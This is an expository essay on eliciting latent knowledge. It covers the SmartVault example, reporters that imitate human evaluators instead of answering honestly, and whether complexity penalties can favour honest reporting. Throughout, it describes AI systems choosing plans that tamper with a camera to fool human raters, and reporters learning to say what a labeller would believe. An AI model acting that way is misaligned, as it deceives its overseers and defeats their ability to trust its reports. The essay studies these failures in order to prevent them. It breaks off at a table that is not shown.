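# Compact laws with expensive consequences as an obstacle to simplicity-based regularizers

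## Honest reporting, imitation of humans, and why a penalty is needed

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts its users cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and its standard example. The main difficulty is that an honest answer and an answer that a human would merely believe can earn exactly the same score in training. One response is to add a penalty on complexity, in the hope that honest reporting is simpler than imitating a human. Whether it is simpler depends partly on the world the system has learned about. The penalty is harder to rely on in worlds, including the one physics describes, where the laws are very short but their consequences take a lot of computation to work out.

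### The SmartVault

In the example, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate some of these forecasts, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for action sequences whose forecasts have high predicted ratings.

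The setup is vulnerable because people rate the video without seeing the room. An action sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post that retells the problem for general readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, so the video looks perfect. The search will choose such plans whenever they rate higher than real protection. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues regard them as an unstable remedy because the owner ends up installing equipment to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI.

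But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken it, its computation must somehow reflect the photograph on the lens. To let the owner read out this information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the same network, called the *reporter*. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and returns an answer.

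Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, and people can supply those answers only when they can tell what happened. A natural source is episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to see. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these episodes will still do so when the plans become too complex for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

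Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simple kind of predictor, a Bayes net. This is a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Fixing some variables changes the probabilities of the rest. They suppose that human understanding is another Bayes net with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

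A *direct translator* is a reporter that computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond, checks which human category covers that location, and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's state. It then makes the inference a person would make after watching the video and answers with that person's conclusion.

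In an easy case, a robber lifts the diamond off its pedestal and leaves, all in view of the camera, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still in the room. The direct translator finds that the diamond is outside the building and answers no. The human simulator works out from the predicted video, which shows an empty pedestal, that a viewer would think the diamond was gone, and also answers no. The human labeler answers no as well, so both reporters have zero loss on this input.

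On a hard input, the thief tapes the photograph over the lens before taking the diamond. The direct translator works as before and answers no. The human simulator answers yes because the video shows a diamond on its pedestal. Nobody can correctly label this case for the training set, because anyone relying on the video would also answer yes.

Labelling errors make things worse. If a trick fools the labeller in even one training episode, the human simulator reproduces the wrong label and the direct translator does not, so the simulator gets the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside because they think developers can do a good deal about it. Developers can count an answer as wrong only when some alternative is unambiguously better, have an AI critic point out how the labeller might be mistaken, or use less training data (a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate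 any error rate well below one in 10,000). Even with perfect labels, the simulator and the translator would have the same loss, which Christiano and colleagues consider the deeper problem.

One proposal for separating the two reporters through better labelling is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows what the trick was. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the label wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more diligent human, who checks all hundred, will get it right and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. Christiano and colleagues also consider labellers with AI assistants and labellers who adopt an entirely new model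 of the world, and conclude that none of these schemes is enough without some further pressure towards the direct translator.

The same two candidates appear in current work on language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction to describe a model whose internal features track the truth while its outputs suit what the evaluator can observe. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains an honest persona to reveal what a model knows, concludes that if someone who sees only the output could have written the training data, simulating that reviewer is the easiest strategy to learn. To avoid this, the paper has the data written by a model that also sees the hidden instructions behind each answer. The data can then distinguish the two candidates, but only where developers have such private information.

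### What feedback alone cannot settle

In June 2026 a formal treatment of the problem turned the informal argument into theorems. It uses a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decision (here, its answer) and for the reward it receives. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent's own model of the world rates most probable. For a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question, the truthful answer and the honest answer are the same, so developers who could always reward true answers would also reward honest ones. In practice, developers can reward only answers that some evaluator judges to be true.

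Suppose *Y* is the true answer to a question, *E* is the evaluator's verdict, and *o* is what the agent observes. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches *E* and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, somewhere in training, the most probable value of *E* given *o* differs from the most probable value of *Y* given *o*. A robustly capable agent is one that follows the best policy on every training distribution, and the best policy under this reward is to give the most probable value of *E* given *o*. So if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent imitates the evaluator. Random mistakes don't have this effect as long as they are rare enough that the true answer is still the best guess of the verdict.

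The companion result assumes an evaluator who is right throughout training and wrong on at least one distribution outside it. For example, an engineer might judge every code sample in the training set correctly but later miss a subtle fault that someone planted on purpose. A goal that rewards truth and a goal that rewards agreement with the engineer have the same optimal policies within training, so an agent with either goal looks perfect there. Outside training, the two goals can call for different behavior. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, in the sense that for all the developers know it might output any of them, then it may output the agent that imitates the engineer's judgments, so no strategy of this kind can guarantee honesty, however good its labels.

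The premise of indifference already contains much of this conclusion. The word "may" matters because the theorem doesn't assign a probability to the imitator. The theorem does show that a developer who wants a guarantee has to favour some capable agents over others on grounds other than their behaviour in training. A penalty on internal structure is one way to do so.

The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. The result on learnable mistakes requires further assumptions, including that the agent's answer affects the world only through its reward. So the tie arises even when the agent and the developers share all their concepts and nothing needs translating. The theorems don't address how hard translation is when the concepts differ, which decides whether a penalty can break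 the tie.

### How a penalty breaks the tie

A *regularizer* is a term that developers add to the training loss to favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. Training then minimises

total = loss + λ × penalty

where the loss measures how badly the reporter's answers fit the labels, the penalty measures some property of the reporter itself, and λ is a positive number that sets the exchange rate between them. (Christiano and colleagues use 0.1 in their pseudocode.) If both reporters fit the data perfectly, the losses cancel, and the two totals differ by λ × (penalty of the direct translator − penalty of the human simulator). The sign of that difference does not depend on λ. Whichever reporter has the smaller penalty wins, even by a single bit, provided that training actually finds the minimum.

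If the labels contain errors, the simulator can lower its loss by some small amount ε by copying the labeller's mistakes. Training then favours the direct translator only when λ times its advantage in penalty exceeds ε. A larger advantage makes bad labels more tolerable, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues look for the right penalty first and worry about data quality afterwards. Raising λ without limit doesn't solve the problem, because eventually a reporter that ignores the question and always gives the same answer has the lowest total of loss and penalty.

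The penalty could measure *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write down a program or model; *running time*, the number of computation steps used to produce an answer; or *circuit depth*, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another, however many processors are available. The shortest possible description length of a program or model is called its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can differ widely. For example, a program that adds a thousand numbers is only a line or two long, and would hardly grow for a million numbers. Adding the thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but a machine that adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishes in ten rounds.

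No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so developers have to substitute something they can measure. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the squared network weights in their pseudocode, but warn that this is probably not the most realistic choice.

The argument for such penalties is that a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think and run it to answer even one question. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator needs only rules for translating the predictor's terms into human ones. If those rules are short and quick to apply, a penalty on length or time will select the honest reporter.

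### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues hold arguments like this one to a demanding standard, which they describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, specifying how the predictor works inside, how humans reason, and which bad reporter training might find. The builder can reply that the scenario is inconsistent or that the strategy would still find the good reporter. If neither reply succeeds, the strategy is rejected, however unlikely the scenario. In the breaker's scenario, the model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and make predictions that show it had the information to answer better.

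The Alignment Research Center soon opened the game to outsiders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that survived all the known counterexamples. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, with awards totalling $274,000 including honourable mentions. Most entries explored approaches that the center's researchers had already considered.

One objection is that no real network would simulate atoms or reason from a tidy set of axioms. In *My research methodology*, Christiano replies that capable networks will probably do something similar in places, and that a method which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on messy reasoning. The builder's scrutiny exposes a flaw in one of the essay's failure stories, in which a predictor simulates the world at the level of atoms. The computer that runs the predictor is part of that world,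 and it cannot simulate itself in full detail. Christiano concedes the point and revises the story to use a predictor whose model is only somewhat lower-level than human concepts, or simply alien to them.

A successful counterexample shows that a penalty cannot guarantee honesty, but experiments are needed to find out how often the penalty would work on the networks that people actually train.

The breaker's most instructive objection to complexity penalties is a world with compact laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by three short rules. The predictor in such a world has a short description but takes an enormous amount of computation to run. A diamond or a person is an intricate pattern among its many variables, so an honest reporter may need more bits and more steps to pick out the pattern than an imitator needs to model a human. The honest reporter cannot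 offset this disadvantage by helping to describe the predictor, because a predictor that consists of a few short laws already has a very short description.

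## Penalties on length and running time in a Game of Life world

An appendix by Christiano and colleagues gives pseudocode for the predictor, the people and both reporters in this case. John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead. A complete statement of the rules only has to give the outcome for a live cell and for a dead cell at each number of live neighbours from zero to eight, which takes 18 yes-or-no entries, or 18 bits. Following the rules takes much more computation, since running a grid of a million cells for a thousand steps requires a billion cell updates.

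### What the predictor represents and what people see

The people in the example see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Recording this count takes about 20 bits, whereas recording the arrangement of live cells in the block takes a million.

The predictor has learned the true rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over histories, where a history gives the state of every cell at every step. The predictor starts from a prior (the probabilities before any observation), assigns zero probability to every history that disagrees with the observed counts, and rescales the rest to sum to one. It then samples a history from the resulting distribution and uses its later counts as the forecast. No machine could do this, since a single block has 2^1,000,000 possible arrangements. The idealisation is useful because it makes clear that the predictor's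 state describes only cells and has no variable for any larger object.

People explain the counts with a short list of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | collisions between objects |
| Stable | varies | stays still | active regions, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | active regions, on 5% of steps |
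| B | 3 | moves back and forth | active regions, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers | active regions, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally, one cell every four steps | active regions, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves in a straight line, two cells every four steps | active regions, on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "stable" are catch-all terms for anything people cannot identify. D is the glider, a shape of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Life is deterministic, so the percentages reflect what people don't know about the cells. People treat any departure from the table as unlikely. They infer objects much as the predictor infers histories, by discarding every sequence of objects that does not match the counts. They can then work out that a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34, or how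 many Es a rectangle contains.

If the blocks do not overlap, the example overstates how precisely people could locate a glider. A glider would change the counts only when it crossed a border between blocks. Because it can travel for thousands of steps between crossings, nobody could place it to within one cell. This does not affect the comparison between the reporters, but people in such a world could confidently label fewer questions than the samples suggest.

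### Two ways to answer the same question

Suppose the question asks for the probability that object *o* is at place *x* at time *t*. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to *o*, goes through the predictor's histories, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern is in the right place at the right time:

translator's answer = sum of P(*h*) over every history *h* with the pattern of *o* at *x* at time *t*

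The human simulator also goes through the histories, but it keeps only the block counts from each one. It runs human inference on those counts, finds the probability that a person would give, and averages the results:

simulator's answer = sum over every history *h* of P(*h*) × P_human(*o* at *x* at time *t*, given the counts in *h*)

The translator and the simulator give different answers when something other than a glider produces a glider's counts. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* points out that Life allows machines that convince observers a glider is present when it is not, at least if the sensors are part of the grid. Suppose the predictor assigns 90% to such a machine and 10% to a real glider, while people, who have never heard of the machine, would assign 99% to a glider for the same counts. The translator then answers 10% and the simulator answers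 99%. In training, the gliders are real and people can recognise them, so both answers are close to 100%.

### The length penalty

A penalty on description length counts the whole human model against the simulator, but only the translation rules against the translator. Christiano and colleagues assume that it takes few bits to describe how to read counts off a history or check a place for a given pattern. Which one is penalized more then depends on whether the translator's stored patterns take more bits to describe than the human model's rules about objects.

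For small objects, the translator is easily shorter than the simulator. A glider fits in a 3-by-3 square of cells, so nine bits record it. The human entry for D has to give size, direction, speed and rate of appearance, which already takes more than nine bits. The simulator also needs the rest of the table, because nobody can attribute a change in the counts to a D without considering the alternatives.

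The result changes as the objects grow. Christiano and colleagues argue that the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the human rules grow more slowly. A moving object with a thousand cells may still need only one row in the table. At some size the patterns take more bits than the rules, and above that size the penalty selects the human simulator.

Developers could try to postpone this point by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one fixed question. The translator would then store a single pattern, while the simulator would still need the whole human model. If the human model takes 10,000 bits and there are five patterns of equal length, a length penalty favors the simulator over a translator for all five once each pattern exceeds 2,000 bits. With a translator for only one pattern, that threshold rises to 10,000 bits.

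The same reasoning applies to a predictor that models the world using physics and a reporter that must say how many people are in a room. If the predictor describes the room as rigid bodies, the translator may be fairly short. It plausibly gets longer as the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields. The human simulator's length stays the same because it depends only on the human model. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, so the translator could not grow forever. The counterexample requires only a world in which the translator has grown longer than the human model.

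The human model may also grow as AI assistants improve, because they help people learn more and a simulator of an assisted person then has more to imitate. But this can probably add only a limited number of bits, since even the best understanding that people could reach by doing science has some fixed length. If the assistants share their parameters with the predictor, much of what they contribute is also available to the reporter without extra bits.

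The appendix's counterexamples leave out one advantage the simulator could have over the translator. A predictor that forecasts footage of people must already model how people behave, and a reporter trained jointly with it could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues consider such reuse almost inevitable under joint training, but they omit it because the simulator can beat the translator without it.

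### Do large patterns need long descriptions?

The weakest step in the length argument is the assumption that a pattern's description grows in proportion to its number of cells. Actual patterns in Life can be used to test this. Enthusiasts call a finite pattern a *spaceship* if it returns to its initial state in a different place, and they give its speed as a fraction of *c*, one cell per step (LifeWiki's *Spaceship* has the full definition). A glider is a spaceship that travels at c/4.

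The Caterpillar is among the largest spaceships ever built. Life Lexicon's *Caterpillar* reports that Gabriel Nivasch completed it in December 2004, based on joint work with Jason Summers and David Bell. It has 11,967,399 live cells in the phase shown in *The Caterpillar spaceship* (2005), the builder's own account, and fills a box 4,195 cells wide and 330,721 high. It travels at 17c/45, or 102 cells upwards every 270 steps.

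If Caterpillars were common in the example's world, people could describe one as an object of about 12 million cells that moves straight up at 17 cells every 45 steps. They might also want to know how its cells are spread out. The box covers about 1,700 blocks, so a full list of block counts would take about 33,000 bits. The file that records the cells themselves is 29 megabytes, or 7 megabytes (about 56 million bits) when zipped. The simulator's description is therefore more than a thousand times shorter than the zipped file.

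The zipped file is far from the shortest possible description, however. The Caterpillar is based on a small pattern that crawls along a trail of blinkers, rows of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical. Many copies of this pattern crawl along parallel trails and send out gliders. The gliders build faster spaceships, which overtake the front and lay new trail there. Nivasch wrote a program that assembled the Caterpillar from handmade parts. That program and its parts also completely describe the Caterpillar, and the description is presumably much shorter, since they do not list the repeated sections cell by cell.

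A family of spaceships that Michael Simkin designed in 2016 is even more regular. His general construction works for a wide range of speeds. The c/8 version has 232,815 live cells, according to LifeWiki's *Caterloopillar* page. Once a translator contains the general construction, adding another member of the family takes little more than the few bits that specify its speed.

Counting live cells can also greatly underestimate a pattern's description length. In November 2022 Life enthusiasts completed a method for making any pattern that gliders can build from 15 gliders, which have 75 live cells in total. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders*, a blog post about the project, explains that the distances between the gliders encode the instructions. A signal bounces back and forth between a construction site and an object that approaches from far away. Each round trip roughly halves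 the remaining distance, and whether the distance divides evenly supplies one bit of the instructions. The first stage of construction alone uses about 1,200,000 bits, so the starting distance must be of the order of 2^1,200,000 cells. Writing down the positions of the 75 live cells would therefore take more than a million bits.

Linear growth does hold for patterns with no structure to exploit. An area of *n* cells has 2^*n* possible patterns, but there are fewer than 2^(*n* − 20) descriptions shorter than *n* − 20 bits, so fewer than one pattern in a million has a description that short. An object comes close to this limit if its shape results from a long series of accidents and every detail matters to what it is. The diamond in the SmartVault does not, because its atoms repeat in a regular lattice. A person has much more irregular detail, but a reporter that counts people doesn't need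 most of it.

Linear growth can also be a good approximation because of how developers measure length. If a network uses separate weights to recognise each part of a pattern, a penalty on squared weights counts every copy of a repeated part, even if a program could describe the repetition in one line. The penalty would count the repeated part only once if the network applied the same weights across the grid.

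Another gap in the appendix's translator is that it stores only one cell pattern for each object. "Active" covers countless patterns and needs a general definition, as do "person" and "diamond" in the real world. Such a definition could make the translator shorter, because it may take fewer bits than any list of examples, or longer, because it may need many exceptions. Christiano and colleagues conclude only that the translator could be longer than the simulator.

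A reporter also doesn't always have to store a pattern to recognise it. It could search for one with the right behaviour, though this would take longer to run. The Alignment Research Center's later essay describes another way to specify a glider, through the correlations it causes. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. The second fires 100 steps after the first on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often as expected by chance. Scientists who know nothing about cells suspect that something travels between the sensors. They train a model to predict the readings, then look for why the model reproduces the correlation. The reason is that five particular cells sometimes appear together at the start and cross both sensors. A new pair of readings counts as a glider if the same explanation applies to it.

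The center originally hoped that the simplest explanation of the training data would leave out unusual causes. In the essay, it judges this approach better than other penalties on reporters but not reliable in every case. It therefore now treats a new case as suspect if any good explanation of the training data fails to cover it, even when a simpler explanation does cover it. However, a real glider from an unusual source, such as a machine that emits gliders, may then also look suspect.

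### The running-time penalty

In Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode, the penalty on running time is the time the reporter takes to answer. This penalty works only if training can change how long the reporter runs. A network that performs the same operations on every input gets the same penalty whether it translates or simulates, so the reporter must be able to stop early or skip work.

Looking up an answer in the predictor's state can take more computation than running human inference. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 variables, where almost any question might require the reporter to read many variables and do something with each. Suppose the translator reads one variable in a thousand, at one step each, and human inference takes 10^9 steps regardless of the predictor's size. The translator then needs 10^8 steps for a predictor with 10^11 variables, a tenth as many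 as human inference, but 10^10 steps for one with 10^13 variables, ten times as many as human inference.

These numbers depend on human inference taking a fixed amount of computation, and it may not. The simulator imitates a person trying as hard as possible to work out what happened, which can be very difficult. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to start afresh. A larger predictor may make more of these inferences in advance, so the computation the translator saves could grow along with the computation it needs. This argument does not apply to a length penalty, so the predictor's size is enough to defeat a penalty on length but not a penalty on time.

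In the Life world, Christiano and colleagues argue that the translator can still be slower. It has to compare every cell of a stored pattern with the grid, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. They assume that if human-scale objects turn out to be large, human observations are correspondingly coarser, so the work of comparing an object with the observations grows more slowly. For a Caterpillar, the translator would check 12 million live cells, while a person would compare about 1,700 counts.

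This estimate covers only one comparison. Human inference requires a comparison for every candidate sequence of objects, and there may be an enormous number of sequences, so the translator might become slower only for extremely large objects. The translator can also save time by checking a sample of cells. If a candidate differs from the stored pattern in 5% of its cells, a random sample of a hundred cells will reveal the difference more than 99% of the time. A sample this small would usually miss a forgery that differs in just a few cells, and an honest reporter is meant to handle such cases.

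The more general counterexample is a world in which human inference is not too hard. If a computer could carry out exact inference in the human model, doing so would take a constant amount of computation, and translation would take more than that once the predictor was large enough. Christiano and colleagues consider exact inference implausible because the real world contains problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Their extreme example is encryption. Recovering the original text from an encrypted message alone takes a prohibitive amount of work, so a simulator that had to do it would be extremely slow.

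However, the simulator may never have to solve such a problem. It only has to match the training labels, and people can't label a question about the content of a message they can't read. If the predictor has also seen only the encrypted message, its state contains no original text for the translator to translate. Encryption would then stop both reporters from answering, so the penalty would not favor the honest one.

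The penalty needs questions that people can answer correctly at labelling time but that a simulator cannot answer without a lot of computation. Developers might be able to produce such questions, because a reporter needs relatively few labelled examples, so people and their AI assistants could use far more computation on each label than the reporter will ever have for one answer. A simulator would have to reproduce the result within its own computational limit, while a translator could read it from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out a dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and they are more hopeful about this case than about any of their previous counterexamples. Requiring answers to be consistent with each other might also make the simulator's task harder.

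They do not have such a dataset, though, and developers would also have to make sure that honest translation is the lowest-penalty way for the reporter to save time. A simulator might instead use shortcuts that happen to work on the training questions. Even a partial success could be useful, because a reporter that uses honest translation as one step in a dishonest strategy still contains the translator, and developers might be able to extract it.

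Where the simulator is both much shorter and much faster than the translator, other tests tend to fail too. Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary when the video stays the same, since an honest reporter should distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one behind a hacked camera. A simulator can pass this test by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible. Other entrants proposed penalising any reporter that another model could easily adapt to predict human behaviour, but a simulator can prevent this by scrambling its own workings. Both tricks make the simulator longer and slower, but if its initial advantage is large enough, it will still be shorter and faster than the translator.

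### How complex can honest translation become?

Any training process searches only among models up to some limit on size and running time. If honest translation can exceed every such limit, no training process will find it, with or without a penalty. Some researchers conclude that the problem is unsolvable unless someone can show that honest translation cannot be too complex.

Defenders of the original problem distinguish the absolute amount of computation a translator needs from the amount relative to the predictor. If a translator always needs 0.1% of the predictor's computation, the absolute amount can grow without limit as predictors grow, but anyone who can run the predictor can also run the translator. Training the two together may be hardly more difficult than training the predictor alone. This would meet Christiano and colleagues' standard that a solution should take about as much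 computation to train and run as the original system.

The case for a relative limit depends on what it means for a predictor to know something. Its defenders say a predictor knows a fact if it behaves differently depending on that fact and gets a lower loss as a result. The translator then has to deal only with the part of the predictor's computation that uses the fact in this way, plus a human model of fixed size.

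Critics reply that useful questions often go beyond what the predictor computes. It might represent the location of the diamond and the boundaries of the vault without working out whether one lies inside the other. That step is easy, but other questions may need much longer calculations, and a person could ask endlessly many questions. Critics also object to the definition. Once a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, events behind the screen may no longer affect the forecast, so the predictor would not count as knowing about them, even though the owner most wants to ask about those events. This objection is weaker if the theft leaves traces later in the video, because the predictor then has to keep track of what happened to forecast the traces.

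A different definition would count something as knowledge only if a short, fast program could read it out of the predictor's state. By this definition, the owner of an encrypted book does not know what the book contains. The definition excludes answers that follow from the predictor's state only after an impossible amount of work. It does not settle how hard it would be to find the program that reads out the knowledge that remains.

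For any finite list of questions, we can bound the computation the translator needs. We break each question into simpler ones until the answers can be read directly from the predictor's state, then add up the computation for all the steps. This could be good enough in practice, because the owner of the SmartVault may need only a handful of questions. However, this method does not bound the computation needed by a reporter that must answer every question honestly.

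None of these limits would fix the running-time penalty, because it compares the translator with the simulator, not with the predictor. The translator in the earlier example reads only 0.1% of the predictor's variables, but the penalty still favors the simulator once the predictor has 10^13 variables.

A relative limit helps even less with description length. In the Life world the predictor's rules take 18 bits, so apart from whatever the predictor needs to describe the starting conditions, a translator with one large stored pattern can be far longer than the predictor. In principle, there may be a short description of the translator based on a list of correct answers to yes-or-no questions that no human can currently answer. Each answer could rule out up to half of the candidate reporters, so a few hundred could be enough to single out the honest one. A program that contained the list and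 searched for a matching reporter would be short, but the search would be immense. Gradient descent on a neural network would be unlikely to find such a program, and the network it does find may need a very long translation.

A more practical reason for optimism is that capable predictors may use concepts close to human ones, particularly if they learn from human language, and the translation would then be short. But this might not last as predictors improve. To forecast what people will do, a predictor benefits more from modeling what people call a tree, including the fakes that fool them, than from modeling what a tree really is. A predictor with unlimited computation would do best by tracking molecules, and the translator would again have to find the trees among them.

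Another argument casts doubt on any penalty that depends only on the reporter. Two predictors can make identical forecasts even though only one represents the theft behind the screen. A reporter that relies on the video alone may report everything the less informed predictor represents, but with the better informed predictor it is a human simulator. Its length is the same in both cases, so a length penalty cannot distinguish them. In practice, the two cases may be easier to tell apart. A direct translator relies on the details of one predictor's internal state and would probably produce nonsense if connected to another, whereas a human simulator would work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

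## Credit for helping to describe the predictor, and how compact laws remove it

A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video the same way. A regularizer can base a penalty on this difference. Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. To decide whether there is a diamond in the room, the translator might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which makes sense only if those variables hold what the dictionary assumes.

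The proposal is to penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Roughly, a reporter works with a predictor if the reporter's answers look plausible to a person who has seen the predictor's forecasts. Developers would add this penalty to the usual one on length or running time.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved the theorem described earlier, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. The theorem does not cover counting predictors, because the count depends on what the reporter would do if developers connected it to predictors other than the real one.

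### How a reporter's bits can do double duty

The logarithm is a number of bits. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a reporter works with only eight predictors of that size. Given the reporter, three more bits are enough to identify the right predictor, so the reporter saves 997 bits. A reporter that works with 2^900 predictors leaves 900 bits to specify, so it saves only 100.

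Christiano and colleagues justify the penalty in these terms. Someone who already knows the human model, and then learns how it corresponds to the predictor's model, has learned a great deal about the predictor. The translator's parameters can therefore do double duty, since they define the reporter and also help to define the predictor. A translator that looks too long by itself might cost little once developers count the reporter and the predictor together:

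total = bits for the reporter + bits for the predictor, given the reporter

The *specificity credit* is the number of bits that the reporter saves in describing the predictor:

credit = bits for the predictor − bits for the predictor, given the reporter

The predictor is the same whichever reporter training selects. The reporter with the lowest total is therefore the one with the lowest value of its own length minus its credit. (People's knowledge of the world also reveals something about the predictor, but it reveals the same amount in every case and cancels out.)

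If the shortest possible description measures every length, the credit is a standard quantity. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) defines the information about one object contained in another by the same subtraction. Writing K(*x*) for the length of the shortest description of *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) for the length when *y* is already known, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a theorem that, up to a small error, comes to this:

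K(reporter) + K(predictor | reporter) = K(predictor) + K(reporter | predictor)

The left side is the total above. On the right, K(predictor) is the same for all reporters, so the penalty effectively measures how many bits it takes to describe each reporter to someone who already has the predictor. The theorem also implies that a reporter and the predictor contain equal amounts of information about each other, so the credit cannot exceed the length of either one.

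Christiano and colleagues advise that the rate of exchange between credit and length must be 1. They don't explain why, but the reason follows from the theorem. If each bit of credit cancels α bits of length, training minimises

K(reporter) − α × credit = K(reporter | predictor) + (1 − α) × credit

When α is 1, the last term disappears and the bits that a reporter shares with the predictor add nothing to the reporter's penalty. When α is smaller, the reporter is still penalized for part of what it shares, which affects the translator most. For example, suppose the translator takes 1,000,000 bits, of which 950,000 also help to describe the predictor, and the simulator takes 100,000 bits and shares none. When α is 1, the translator has the lower penalty, at 50,000 bits compared with the simulator's 100,000. Lowering α to 0.9 raises the translator's penalty to 145,000 bits, so the simulator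 is preferred.

When α is larger than 1, a reporter improves its score by copying the predictor, because each copied bit adds one bit to its length and more than one bit to its credit. Both reporters would therefore score best by including a complete copy. They would then have the same credit and again differ only in K(reporter | predictor), so the higher rate would not help the honest one.

### Estimating the credit by training another predictor

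Nobody can count the predictors that work with a reporter. Christiano and colleagues replace the count with a measure of how hard it is to find one, and they use squared network weights in place of bits. Their algorithm starts with a copy of the real predictor and trains this copy, the alternative predictor, to minimise

L = implausibility of the reporter's answers + size of the predictor

To measure implausibility, the alternative predictor invents a video, a person asks a question about it, the reporter answers from the alternative's internal state, and the person judges the answer. Gradient descent can shrink any part of the alternative that the reporter does not need. The penalty on the reporter is then

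L(real predictor) − L(alternative predictor) + size of the reporter

The difference between the first two terms estimates how much of the predictor the reporter leaves unspecified. The difference is large for a human simulator, because the alternative can lose almost everything except the ability to produce believable videos. It should be smaller for a translator, because the alternative has to keep the variables that the dictionary refers to.

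One way the estimate can go wrong is if the simplest alternative is a predictor that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen. Its videos show a diamond on a pedestal, and both reporters describe them plausibly, so the comparison gives no information about either reporter. Christiano and colleagues would exclude such a predictor by also checking conditional probabilities, because it assigns far too low a probability to almost every event.

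A reporter could also make the search for an alternative so difficult that it stops near its starting point. The algorithm would then credit the reporter with determining nearly the whole predictor. Christiano and colleagues suggest training one alternative continuously alongside the real predictor, which would save computation and, they say, is also needed to keep the reporter from obstructing the search. They think a real version of the algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter helps to compress each step of training.

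A human simulator can also get too much credit even if the search is perfect. It can store the size of the real predictor and output nonsense whenever it is given a smaller one. Storing the size of a 10^9-bit predictor takes about 30 bits. No smaller alternative will work with this simulator, so the algorithm gives it credit for all 10^9 bits. The correct credit is at most about 30 bits, because an astronomical number of predictors have the same size. Developers could prevent this by padding every smaller alternative with random material before giving it to the reporter. It would be better to estimate the probability of picking the real predictor from among all those that work with the reporter, as the original argument requires.

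### A law of 200 bits

Even an exact calculation of the credit fails when the predictor has a short description. The reporter's bits can also help describe the predictor only if that description would take many bits without them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that models the world through low-level physics. It has a variable for every atom at every moment, but all the atoms obey the same laws. A network this large can have such a short description only if it reuses the same few parameters many times.

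The rules of the Alignment Research Center's prize contest list this case as a counterexample that every entry had to handle. In this case, the predictor is very large, but its description is shorter than the human model by an arbitrarily wide margin. The rules mention simple, widely applicable heuristics for thinking as well as physical laws, so the problem could also arise for a predictor that reasons about the world without simulating it.

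Suppose the law takes 200 bits, the translator 1,000,000 and the simulator 100,000. In the table, the translator receives all the credit this law allows. The table also shows the same calculation for a messy predictor of 10^9 bits, assuming that 95% of the translator's bits help to describe that predictor.

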